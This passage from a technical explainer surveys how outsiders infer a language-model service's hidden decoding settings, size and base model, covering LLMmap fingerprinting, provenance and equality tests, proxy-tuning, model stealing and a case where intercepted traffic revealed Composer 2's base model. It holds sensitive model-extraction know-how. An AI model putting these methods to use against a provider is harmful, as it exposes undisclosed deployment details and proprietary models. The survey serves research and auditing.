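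The width estimates are also much rougher than those from the 2024 method, which were usually off by at most one. Ellis and colleagues tested 32 open models and rounded each estimate to a multiple of 128, because real widths are usually multiples of 128. The average error was 23%, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Four estimates were exactly right and 12 were within 10%. For a model with a width of 4,096, a 23% error gives an estimate of roughly 3,150 or 5,040, so the method often couldn't distinguish a width of 4,096 from one of 5,120.

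NightVision also estimates the number of layers and parameters from the time a service takes to produce its first token. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, and how quickly the delay grows with prompt length depends on the model's width and number of layers. For models of at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was off by about 53% on average when the width estimate was accurate. An error of that size would put a 70-billion-parameter model at about 33 billion or 107 billion. Hidden reasoning would probably make the timing harder to interpret, because the model generates its reasoning before the first visible token.

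NightVision would not work on OpenAI's interface as documented, because it needs values for thousands of tokens per prompt, including improbable ones, and OpenAI returns the placeholder for every token outside the top 20. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.X return no values. For services like these, Ellis and colleagues point to a method by Li (2026) that estimates the number of parameters from text alone. The method scores a model's answers to questions about obscure facts, which it can only have memorised, and compares the score with those of open models of known size.

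### What twenty values reveal

The precision study by Zhang and colleagues needs only a single call with 20 log probabilities, much less data than NightVision. It relies on the regular spacing of logits in coarse number formats, which is 0.125 for BF16 logits between 16 and 32. If an interface returns log probabilities accurate enough to measure each gap to within 0.001, a gap between two 32-bit logits would fall within 0.001 of a multiple of 0.125 only about 1.6% of the time. The chance of four gaps in a row doing so is about one in 15 million, so in this simple case five log probabilities would be enough to distinguish BF16 from 32-bit logits. A real test also has to handle logits outside this range, where the spacing is different, and distinguish between several formats.

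The same regularity could reveal something about the temperature that ordinary counting can't. If a service with BF16 logits returns values computed after a temperature of 0.8, the gaps become multiples of 0.125 / 0.8 = 0.15625. This spacing wouldn't identify the temperature uniquely, because logits between 8 and 16 have a spacing of 0.0625, which a temperature of 0.4 also turns into 0.15625. Doubling all the logits and the temperature is still undetectable, since the spacing of floating-point numbers doubles too.

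Recovering hidden prompts takes far more than 20 log probabilities per output token. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from the probabilities behind several consecutive output tokens. Complete distributions would be too large an input, but because of the softmax bottleneck, they could compress each one without loss to about as many numbers as the hidden state has entries. This let them include more output tokens. For a model with a width of 4,096, the method still needs thousands of log probabilities per output token. An outsider can compute these for an open-weight model. A list of 20 provides less than 1% of them, and outsiders can no longer use a logit bias to get the rest from OpenAI's interface.

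## How can an outsider tell which public model a service runs on?

The reference-model route works only if the outsider picks the right public model. Naseh and colleagues expect that outsiders can identify it by comparing outputs, because different models rank the possible next tokens differently and decoding doesn't change the ranking. An outsider could therefore compare the ranking in the service's output with each candidate model's ranking.

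### Does the order of tokens identify the model?

The claim about decoding holds for temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, which all preserve the order of the tokens they keep. It fails for a frequency penalty, another common setting, which lowers the logits of tokens already in the text.

A hidden prompt can also change the order of the tokens. The table shows the effect of a hidden prompt that raises the logit of C in the four-token model by 1. The last column shows the similar public model from the earlier examples.

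| Token | Right model | Right model with hidden prompt | Similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Order | A, B, C, D | A, C, B, D | A, B, C, D |

Both candidates match the service's order if there is no hidden prompt, but neither does if there is one, because the outsider can run them only on the user's words. An outsider who wrongly picks the similar model and uses its probabilities would seriously misjudge the temperature, estimating 0.34 when the true value is 0.5.

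The order is also hard to measure when two tokens have similar probabilities. In the "Students opened their" example, the service emits "eyes" with probability 0.149 and "doors" with probability 0.133. After 1,000 queries, there is about a 17% chance that "doors" has appeared more often than "eyes". After 10,000, the chance is about 0.1%. If the service uses greedy search, only the top token appears, so repeating the query doesn't reveal the order of the others.

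### Comparing top tokens over many prompts

A single prompt settles little, but over many prompts the right model should agree with the service more often than other models do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on this idea. For a candidate $f$ and a service $g$, they count the share of $T$ random prompts on which both have the same top token:

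$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

Testers avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue with "be". If the service samples its output at random, they have to repeat each prompt and take the most common answer.

Unrelated models sometimes agree, so no fixed rate of agreement proves that one model descends from another. The test therefore also compares the service with a set of control models. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate agrees with the service significantly more often than every other model does, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Suppose the service agrees with one candidate on 60% of prompts and with the next closest model on 50%. A lead that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time with 100 prompts, but only about four times in a million with 1,000.

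Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Their test found 80–90% of the true parent–descendant pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it reported were correct. However, the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and many commercial services run far larger ones.

Heavy fine-tuning can make a descendant too different from its parent for the test to match them. The test can also give a false match when two developers train on similar data, or when the control models are so unlike the candidate that ordinary similarity looks like evidence of descent. A hidden prompt would probably reduce the service's agreement with every model, including the right one. The right model could still agree most with the service, but the margin might be too small to be significant.

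Two other tests of descent need more information about the candidate. *Stemma* (2026) requires the candidate's logits, which an outsider can compute for any open-weight model, but only text from the service. It is meant to recognise related models even when their deployment settings differ. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the candidate's training data. Later examples weaken the effects of earlier ones, so a descendant's behaviour should correlate with that order. This test suits a developer who suspects that someone is using its model, but an outsider rarely knows the training order.

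### Asking questions that set models apart

These tests need a list of candidates that includes the right model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) narrows the list with eight chosen questions. A good question gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model, whatever its hidden prompt and decoding settings.

Asking for the model's name is unreliable. Few of the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested identified themselves correctly, and several gave another model's name. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, answered that it was GPT-4. The researchers think this usually happens because developers have trained their models on text from other models. A wrong answer can still be distinctive, and "Who created you?" was one of the more useful questions. Other useful prompts include questions about the model's training data, prompts that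 mix several languages, and requests that the model will refuse, since the wording of refusals varies between models.

A small neural network then reads the questions and answers and picks one of 42 model versions. To train it, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each version, with different temperatures, frequency penalties and hidden prompts. Some applications also added retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. When tested on applications with hidden prompts and templates it had never seen, the network named the right version 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% with three.

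LLMmap therefore works well despite hidden prompts, at least in simulation; the researchers did not try it on anyone else's applications. Fine-tuning caused more errors. The worst result, about 85%, was for Llama 3 70B Instruct, which the network often confused with closely related models such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. Such mistakes may even help an outsider looking for a base model, because a provider's private fine-tune won't be among the 42 versions, and the network might well return the base model it came from.

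The 42 versions date from 2024 or earlier. For newer models, Pasquini and colleagues offer a variant that turns a model's answers into a numerical signature and looks for the closest match in a database. Users can add a new model's signature without retraining the network. This variant was right 91% of the time for models it had trained on and 81% for models it hadn't, so the second figure is the better guide for a model from 2026.

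### Testing whether two models are the same

Once there is a single candidate, the outsider can test whether the service's text has the same distribution as the candidate's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send both the same prompts and count the positions at which two completions have the same token. If the models are the same, completions from different sources should match as often as completions from one source. With $y$ and $y'$ drawn from the candidate, $w$ and $w'$ from the service, and $k$ the number of matching positions, the distance between the two is

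$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,w)]$$

Gao and colleagues simulated the test on open models, with 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt. It detected quantised models (copies stored with fewer bits per number) and watermarked ones with a median success rate of 77.4%, but was much weaker at detecting 16-bit copies. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It always detected when one model was swapped for another, except within the Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75% for some pairs.

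They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. All of Perplexity's endpoints were among the 11. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and it produced less varied text than Meta's. Either a different model or a temperature below the requested 1 could explain this.

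That ambiguity is a serious problem for the reference-model route. The test assumes that both sides use the same decoding settings, but the outsider in Naseh and colleagues' attack is still trying to find those settings. For one-token completions, the distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the service runs the four-token model at temperature 0.5 and the outsider samples the same model at temperature 1, the distance is 0.067. If the service instead runs the similar model at temperature 1, the distance is 0.0036, so the wrong model would look nearly nineteen times closer than the right one.

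The rank-based uniformity test has the same difficulty. *DiFR* (2025) describes a tester who takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the candidate, then ranks the service's answer among them by its probability under the candidate. If the two distributions are the same, every rank is equally likely over many prompts. A lower temperature makes the service's answers cluster among the more probable ones, even if it runs the candidate model.

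The outsider can avoid this by checking whether one temperature explains all the output. If the true temperature is 0.5, the right model gives an estimate of 0.5 for every pair of tokens. The similar model gives 0.34 for A and B, 0.43 for A and C, and 0.44 for A and D. With 10,000 queries, the first two estimates each have a standard error below 0.01, so the difference between them would be obvious. The audit method API-TAIL similarly looks for responses that no temperature can explain. A hidden prompt can still invalidate the check, because it changes the gaps between the logits.

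A service that fails an equality test may also still be based on the candidate model, since a quantised or fine-tuned copy should fail too. Such tests are better suited to audits, where any undisclosed change matters. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to agents, which act by calling tools such as a file search. It compares how often two systems choose each tool in response to the same prompts.

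### How a developer identified the model behind Composer 2

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor released a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was based on another company's model. VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn found the base model within hours by routing the Cursor application's traffic through a local program that displayed each request. One request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning.

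Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and one of its founders said leaving it out of the announcement had been a mistake. The company also stopped users from intercepting requests in this way, as it already had for the previous model, Composer 1.5. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 also starts from Kimi's weights.

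The identification is well documented, but it came from a leaked name, so it doesn't show whether comparing outputs would have worked. Composer 2 would have been a hard test because Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. Nikolić and colleagues warn that their test can miss models with this much additional training. Fynn found the right base model, but that model's probabilities may differ considerably from Composer 2's.

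### When there is no public model

If a service runs a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, outsiders have no weights from which to compute probabilities, but they may still be able to identify the model. LLMmap recognised three OpenAI and three Anthropic models from their text alone, with accuracies between 94% and 99%.

Identifying a closed model is useful if the provider is a different company from the developer. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker can then query the developer's own interface, which usually has looser limits than the application. An outsider can use that interface as the reference model, in place of downloaded weights, if it returns log probabilities, as it does for GPT-4.1, or lets users control the sampling settings. For GPT-6 Astra, it does neither. Even with a suitable interface, the outsider has to allow for the provider's hidden prompt. If the provider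 has paid the developer to host a private fine-tuned version, the public version is only an approximation of it.

This method cannot work when a developer offers a model only inside its own product and did not build it on a public model. The outsider then has no reference model to query, and could at best try to train a copy on the product's output.

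## How close is the public model once the provider adds a prompt or fine-tunes?

Even the right public model only approximates the service's internal token probabilities if the provider has added a hidden prompt or fine-tuned it. The temperature formula works only when the probabilities the outsider computes are very close to the service's.

### One story and one hidden prompt

Naseh and colleagues argue that a hidden prompt matters less as the user's text gets longer. They tested this with a roughly 800-word story about a girl who finds a magic book and defeats a dark sorceress. To simulate a deployed service, they put a 28-word instruction before the story, asking the model to complete a tale about a young woman who must learn to use her magical powers to save her kingdom. For both GPT-2 and GPT-3, the KL divergence between the model's next-token distributions with and without the instruction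 fell as the query grew longer.

They then gave the service known decoding settings and estimated them with the reference's probabilities.

| Model | Setting | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Temperature | 0.65 | 0.640 ± 0.008 |
| GPT-2 | Temperature | 0.80 | 0.793 ± 0.011 |
| GPT-2 | Temperature | 0.90 | 0.892 ± 0.011 |
| GPT-2 | Nucleus threshold | 0.70 | 0.7245 ± 0.006 |
| GPT-2 | Nucleus threshold | 0.80 | 0.821 ± 0.005 |
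| GPT-2 | Nucleus threshold | 0.90 | 0.916 ± 0.005 |
| GPT-3 | Nucleus threshold | 0.70 | 0.712 ± 0.037 |
| GPT-3 | Nucleus threshold | 0.80 | 0.798 ± 0.017 |
| GPT-3 | Nucleus threshold | 0.90 | 0.891 ± 0.018 |

These errors are small, but the table holds less evidence than its nine rows suggest. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, while the true inner probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The outsider divides $\ln(q_1/q_2)$ by the log ratio of the final probabilities, which equals $\ln(p_1/p_2)/T$. The estimate $\hat T$ therefore satisfies

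$$\frac{\hat T}{T} = \frac{\ln(q_1/q_2)}{\ln(p_1/p_2)}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the temperature, so with one prompt and one pair of tokens, the relative error is the same at every temperature. The three temperature rows are therefore close to one test run three times. The estimates are 1.5%, 0.8% and 0.9% too low, which fits a single error of about 1% plus sampling noise. There are no temperature results for GPT-3.

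The GPT-2 thresholds are all too high by more than three times the stated margins, so sampling noise doesn't explain the excess. Part of it may be the usual overshoot of the kept probability mass above the threshold, but the experiment can't separate this from errors in the reference.

The story was also an easy case. The hidden prompt only summarises the visible text, and Naseh and colleagues concede that the method works only when the prompt and the text share a context. The query ends with "And so, Sarah's", and the same three words occur earlier in the story, followed by "adventures". The model could repeat "adventures" with or without the hidden prompt. A real provider's prompt is more likely to contain things that the user's text doesn't, such as a required tone or format.

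### Does distant text matter?

Naseh and colleagues explain their result by citing Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), who found that distant context has little effect on a model's local decisions. Vakilian, Wang and colleagues tested this more recently in *Short-Context Dominance* (2025). They hid the beginnings of passages of up to 7,000 tokens from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured how much of the end each model needed to predict the next token. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough.

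This is better evidence for the claim about the top token than for the claim about probabilities. The test included only positions where the model predicted the correct token, and a prediction counted only if it led the runner-up by at least 0.2. When Vakilian and colleagues instead required the whole distribution to stay close to the one produced from the full text, the models often needed much more text. Under the stricter of two thresholds, many of the shorter passages needed either very little context or nearly all of it.

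Even that stricter threshold is loose for this purpose, because it allows a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.1. This distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and so stays finite even if one of them gives a token zero probability. For two similar distributions, a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.04, more than 20 times the 0.0017 that Naseh and colleagues measured between runs with identical settings.

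Developers train chat models to keep following the instructions at the start of a conversation, however long it runs, so a hidden prompt also differs from ordinary distant text. Cutting the opening pages off a government report doesn't test the effect of this training.

Recent work suggests that a prompt can shift next-token probabilities substantially, with most of the shift in a few tokens. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the distribution after a prompt that signals the user's identity with the distribution after a neutral one. In the strongly shifted samples that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens from vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 accounted for over 90% of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. These were the first tokens of content words associated with the identity. Some, such as the start of a culturally specific film title,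 may be quite probable after one prompt and almost impossible after the other.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) calls this kind of movement "prompt shift" and studies it by repeating the input or adding "Let's think step by step". Neither study uses a commercial provider's system prompt or tries to estimate decoding settings, so the size of the effect in a typical product is still unknown.

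When a shift is concentrated in a few tokens, the outsider's temperature estimate depends heavily on which tokens they compare. In the earlier four-token example, the hidden prompt raises the logit of C by 1. If the service runs at temperature 0.5, A and B still give the correct temperature because the prompt doesn't change their ratio. But the prompt shrinks the gap between the logits of A and C from 1.204 to 0.204, so an outsider who uses the old gap would get a temperature of 2.95 from that pair. In the samples from the personalisation study, the affected tokens were not generic function words, so a hidden prompt might distort a pair like "the" and "a" less than a pair of nouns, though nobody seems to have tested this.

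### How an error in the reference spreads

The similar public model in the earlier examples had a small KL divergence but gave a poor temperature, and the same can happen with a much closer reference. Suppose that a reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.48 and 0.27 instead of 0.50 and 0.25, and is exactly right about C and D. The KL divergence is

$$0.50 \ln\frac{0.50}{0.48} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.27} \approx 0.0012$$

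which is below the 0.0017 for identical settings. Yet the reference's log ratio is ln(0.48/0.27) = 0.575 instead of 0.693, which is 17% too small. The estimated temperature is also 17% too small, at 0.415 instead of 0.5.

More queries don't reduce the error from the reference. With 10,000 queries, the sampling error is about 0.01, so the outsider's temperature estimate of 0.415 would look precise, even though the error from the reference is more than eight times as large.

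The table shows what the same reference gives for every pair of tokens.

| Pair | True log ratio | Reference's log ratio | Estimated temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.693 | 0.575 | 0.415 |
| A and C | 1.204 | 1.163 | 0.483 |
| A and D | 1.609 | 1.569 | 0.487 |
| B and C | 0.511 | 0.588 | 0.575 |
| B and D | 0.916 | 0.993 | 0.542 |
| C and D | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.500 |

The formula divides the reference's error by the true log ratio, so tokens with very different probabilities give better estimates. The reference is equally wrong about A in the second and third rows, but the error matters less for A and D because their probabilities are further apart. Estimates are worst when two tokens are nearly tied. In the "Students opened their" example, the inner probabilities of "eyes" and "doors" are 0.064 and 0.059. A reference that gave both tokens 0.0615 would have a KL divergence of only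 0.0001, but its log ratio would be zero, making the estimated temperature zero too.

Errors in the reference probabilities affect estimates of nucleus thresholds less. The kept mass calculated from one token is off by only the same percentage as that token's reference probability (4% for A and 8% for B). If the nucleus contains A and B, adding their reference probabilities gives exactly the true kept mass of 0.75, because the two errors cancel.

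### Would averaging over prompts help?

The six temperatures in the table average 0.50, partly by luck. An outsider might similarly be able to reduce the reference's errors by averaging estimates from many prompts. If each prompt's estimate were off by about 17% in a random direction, the average over 100 prompts would be off by about 1.7%. This need not take many more queries, because the maximum-likelihood method described earlier can pool single tokens from many positions.

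However, averaging over prompts doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If the service's logits are twice the reference's at every position, the estimated temperature is half the true one on every prompt, and so is the average. Temperature can't be found from text alone because of this same ambiguity between the scale of the logits and the temperature. The reference is meant to resolve the ambiguity by supplying the scale, but it can't do this if its scale is wrong.

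A hidden prompt would plausibly cause errors of this kind, because it can change how spread out a model's predictions are. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure this spread in *LLM Probability Concentration* with the branching factor, which is $e$ raised to the average entropy per token, or roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. For the four-token model it is 3.35 rather than 4, because the probabilities are uneven. The researchers expected more informative prompts to reduce the branching factor by making models more confident. In their tests, the amount of information mainly affected where the branching factor started and how fast it fell, and it ended up at roughly the same level.

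A service with an informative hidden prompt would then be more confident than the reference, especially early in its answer, and the outsider would mistake the extra confidence for a lower temperature. The three temperature estimates in the Sarah experiment were all slightly low, as this predicts, but an error of 1% on one story is weak evidence. The later convergence fits Naseh and colleagues' finding that a long text reduces the difference.

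In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, pooling all 200 tokens of a text didn't remove such errors when the model making the estimate differed from the one that wrote the text. Estimates were better when both were base models, which have had no training as assistants, or both were fine-tuned. So if a service runs a fine-tuned model, a public fine-tuned version is probably a better reference than the base model, even if the provider has trained its own copy further.

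### What fine-tuning changes

The best-known measurement of the effects of tuning appears to support using the public model as a reference. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared chat models with their base models on 1,000 questions. The chat model wrote each answer by greedy search. At each position, the base model received the question and the answer so far, and ranked the possible next tokens. For Llama 2 7B, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Results for two other pairs were similar. The tokens whose rank had changed most mostly concerned style and safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the facts in an answer usually came from tokens that the base model also ranked first.

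But a shared top token doesn't mean a shared probability, as the model with doubled logits shows.

Later work compares whole distributions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. On answers to competition mathematics problems, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models was near zero at more than 83% of positions with a training recipe called DAPO, and at more than 98% with the more conservative SimpleRL. Where the distributions did change, training mostly moved probability between tokens that were already candidates.

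Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example texts, changed many more positions than DAPO did and greatly lowered the model's entropy. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' ranking method to newer models, also found that supervised fine-tuning shifts more tokens than reinforcement learning does. How far an outsider can trust a reference therefore depends on the type of training as well as the amount, and outsiders usually don't know either.

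Even the figures for reinforcement learning make the reference model seem more useful than it is. In *Sparse but Critical*, the unchanged positions were mostly ones where the base model was already confident. After "2 + 2 =", for example, both models would almost certainly write "4". Such positions are nearly useless for estimating temperature, because the service emits the same token almost every time. An outsider needs positions where the model is uncertain. *Nudging* (2024) found that tuned and base models disagree more often at those positions, in three pairs of models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo families.

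Lin and colleagues found that the KL divergence between tuned and base models was highest at the start of an answer and declined from there. The first token is the only one that an outsider can always count by repeating a prompt, because sampled answers soon diverge. The counting method therefore depends on the position where a base model is the least reliable reference for the tuned one. The maximum-likelihood method can use later tokens, since the outsider can run the reference model on whatever the service has written so far.

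### How tuning can look like a low temperature

Tuning for chat narrows the distribution, which is the clearest problem for the reference route. Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks from exam questions to story writing. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as tenfold at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2.

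Suppose that tuning halves the branching factor of the four-token model, from 3.35 to 1.67, just by multiplying all the logits by the same number. The tuned probabilities are then about 0.853, 0.113, 0.026 and 0.008. If the service runs this model at temperature 1, an outsider who uses the base model as a reference gets

$$\hat T = \frac{\ln(0.50/0.25)}{\ln(0.853/0.113)} \approx 0.34$$

All six pairs of tokens give this value, apart from rounding, so checking that the pairs agree would not reveal the mistake. Neither would running more queries or trying more prompts.

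In this example, the base model at temperature 0.34 produces exactly the same text as the tuned model at temperature 1. An outsider who wrongly concluded that the service runs the base model at 0.34 could therefore still reproduce its output. But the estimate would be badly misleading if they wanted to learn what the provider chose or reuse the provider's setting on another model.

Real tuning doesn't scale all logits equally. It also promotes particular tokens, which makes the pairs disagree, so the outsider can see that something is wrong. Tuning leaves less to find, too, because with a branching factor of 1.2 the model has hardly any alternatives for a temperature or nucleus setting to act on. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason decoding settings affect tuned models less.

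### Adding the effect of tuning to the base model

If a base model is too far from the tuned service, an outsider might try to estimate what the tuning did and add it. A method called proxy-tuning does this. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, designed it to give a large model the benefits of fine-tuning without changing its weights. They take a small model in two versions, one tuned and one untuned, and add the difference between their logits to the logits of the large untuned model:

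$$\tilde z_i = z_i^{\text{large}} + \left(z_i^{\text{small, tuned}} - z_i^{\text{small, untuned}}\right)$$

As *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains, a tuned model's logits equal the base model's logits plus the change due to tuning, and proxy-tuning replaces that unknown change with the one measured on a small model. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so each token's new probability is proportional to the large base model's probability times the factor by which tuning changed the small model's.

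In the table, the large base model is the four-token model, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| Token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Factor | Proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.133 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.360 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.107 |

Suppose the provider's large tuned model gives A and B probabilities of 0.42 and 0.16, and the service runs at temperature 0.5. Using the untuned model would lead to a temperature estimate of 0.36, and using the proxy-tuned one would lead to 0.57. The proxy-tuned estimate is closer but still 14% too high.

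Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, using the 7-billion-parameter model as the small one. On a set of tests for chat models, the proxy closed 91% of the gap between the untuned and tuned models at 13 billion parameters, and 88% at 70 billion. These percentages are based on average test scores, and results on individual tests vary widely. The table shows some of the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The first three come from chat tuning, the fourth from tuning on trivia questions, and the last two from tuning on code.

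| Test | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (instructions) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM (arithmetic problems) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| TruthfulQA (open answers) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| TriviaQA | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% |
| CodexEval (code) | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% |
| DS-1000 (code) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% |

The 121% on TruthfulQA is good for someone who wants a useful model, but it is an error for an outsider estimating the tuned model's probabilities, because the proxy does something that the tuned model doesn't. The study measures how well the models perform, not how closely their probabilities match, so it gives no direct evidence that proxy-tuned probabilities are accurate enough for the temperature formula. The low figures for code are another reason for caution, because the code specialist had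 gone through a great deal of extra training, much like the model behind Composer 2, and little of that training's effect carried over to the larger model.

The method also needs the right pair of small models, which must share the large model's vocabulary. Working with bytes instead of tokens can remove the need for a shared vocabulary, and *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* reports that a byte-level version improved on both the untuned Llama 3.1 and the small tuned model. Finding the right pair is harder. A developer may publish small models tuned in much the same way as a larger one, but a provider that fine-tunes on private data has no reason to publish a small version.

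An outsider could instead create the small tuned model by training it on the service's answers. The large public model would then supply most of the knowledge, and the small model would supply only the change made by tuning. But a model trained on sampled text learns the service's decoding settings along with the tuning, so the proxy would include both. Proxy-tuning can help determine the temperature only if the small tuned model comes from somewhere other than the service's sampled text.

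### Where the reference stops being usable

The reference can be less accurate when the two tokens' probabilities are further apart. To estimate a temperature to within 10%, the outsider needs the log of the ratio between those probabilities to within 10%. For A and B, whose true ratio is 2, the reference's ratio must lie between 1.87 and 2.14. For two tokens whose true ratio is 20, it can lie anywhere from 14.8 to 27, but the outsider needs more queries to count the rarer token.

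An unmodified model behind a hidden prompt can meet this standard if the visible text is long and already covers what the prompt says, though the evidence for this, the Sarah experiment, is thin. No comparable result exists for a short question to a chat service with an unknown system prompt, and the four-token example shows how badly a single promoted token can distort the estimate. The outsider can at least notice that distortion, because different pairs of tokens give different temperatures.

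An outsider can't rely on the public base model to estimate a service's temperature once the provider has fine-tuned it. After light reinforcement learning, the base model's probabilities may still be accurate at many positions, but the outsider can't tell which ones from the service's text. Supervised or chat tuning narrows the distribution, which looks like a lower temperature, and averaging doesn't remove the error. A public chat version of the same model may still work as a reference if the provider has changed it only slightly.

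An outsider can find the value of $k$ in top-k sampling despite these changes if top-k is the last step, because this only requires counting distinct tokens. To find the other settings of a heavily tuned service, the outsider would need a model with the same tuning, or a copy of the tuned model. Knowing the base model makes such a copy easier to train. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Last One Standing*, trained copies from the same base model as their targets, and with 1,000 queries the copies matched the targets' answers over 80% of the time. However, the tasks were text classification, and the researchers compared only the chosen labels, not the probabilities.

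## Can a copy trained on the service's outputs reproduce its probabilities?

If a provider has fine-tuned its model too heavily for the public base model to substitute for it, an outsider can still try model stealing, or training a copy on the service's answers. The copy can reproduce much of what the service does, but it is a poor guide to the model's internal probabilities because the answers it learns from already reflect the service's decoding settings.

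### Doing the task and matching the model

Early work copied models built for narrow tasks. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna and colleagues copied services based on BERT, an early Google language model, that classified sentences or answered questions. Their queries could be random strings of words, and a few hundred dollars' worth produced a copy that performed only slightly worse than the original. Wallace and colleagues (2020) copied three commercial translation systems and came within 0.6 points of them on BLEU, a 100-point score for overlap with human translations.

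In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens. Human raters found the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but the copies had learned its style and not its factual accuracy. More targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training text barely covered.

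These results mostly describe accuracy, which is how well the copy does the task. Fidelity is how closely the copy's outputs match the original's on every input, including those the original gets wrong. Suppose an original and its copy each label 90% of texts correctly, with two labels to choose from. They always agree if they mislabel the same texts, but they disagree on 20% of the texts if they have no errors in common.

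The temperature formula needs more than matching answers, because two models can always choose the same top token and still give it different probabilities.

### Why a text-trained copy learns the final distribution

Training on text rewards the copy for giving a high probability to each token that the service emitted. If the service emits token $i$ with final probability $p'_i$ and the copy gives it probability $c_i$, the average loss per token is

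$$-\sum_i p'_i \ln c_i = H(p') + D(p' \,\|\, c)$$

The first term is the entropy of the final distribution, which training can't change. The second is the KL divergence between the final distribution and the copy's. The best possible copy therefore reproduces the final distribution, and the inner probabilities don't appear in the formula.

At temperature 0.5, the four-token service has final probabilities of 0.725, 0.181, 0.065 and 0.029, with an entropy of 0.824. A copy with the correct inner probabilities would have a loss of 0.944. More training would reduce the loss to 0.824 by moving the copy from the inner probabilities to the final ones.

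With this perfect copy, the temperature formula gives 1 whatever the provider chose:

$$\hat T = \frac{\ln(c_1/c_2)}{\ln(p'_1/p'_2)} = \frac{\ln(p'_1/p'_2)}{\ln(p'_1/p'_2)} = 1$$

The test for nucleus sampling fails in the same way. With a threshold of 0.7 and no temperature setting, A has a final probability of 0.667, and the copy gives it the same probability. The ratio is 1, which would suggest that the service cuts off no tokens. With greedy search, the loss is lowest when the copy gives A a probability of 1, so the copy learns nothing about how close B's probability was to A's.

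This is a deduction from the loss function, not an experimental finding.

An imperfect copy may give some other temperature, but that number isn't informative either, because it depends on how long the outsider trained the copy. If the outsider starts from a model with the correct inner probabilities and stops training when the gap between the logits of A and B is halfway from 0.693 to 1.386, the formula gives 0.75. Stopping earlier would give a lower number, and stopping later a higher one.

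### Three ways around the problem

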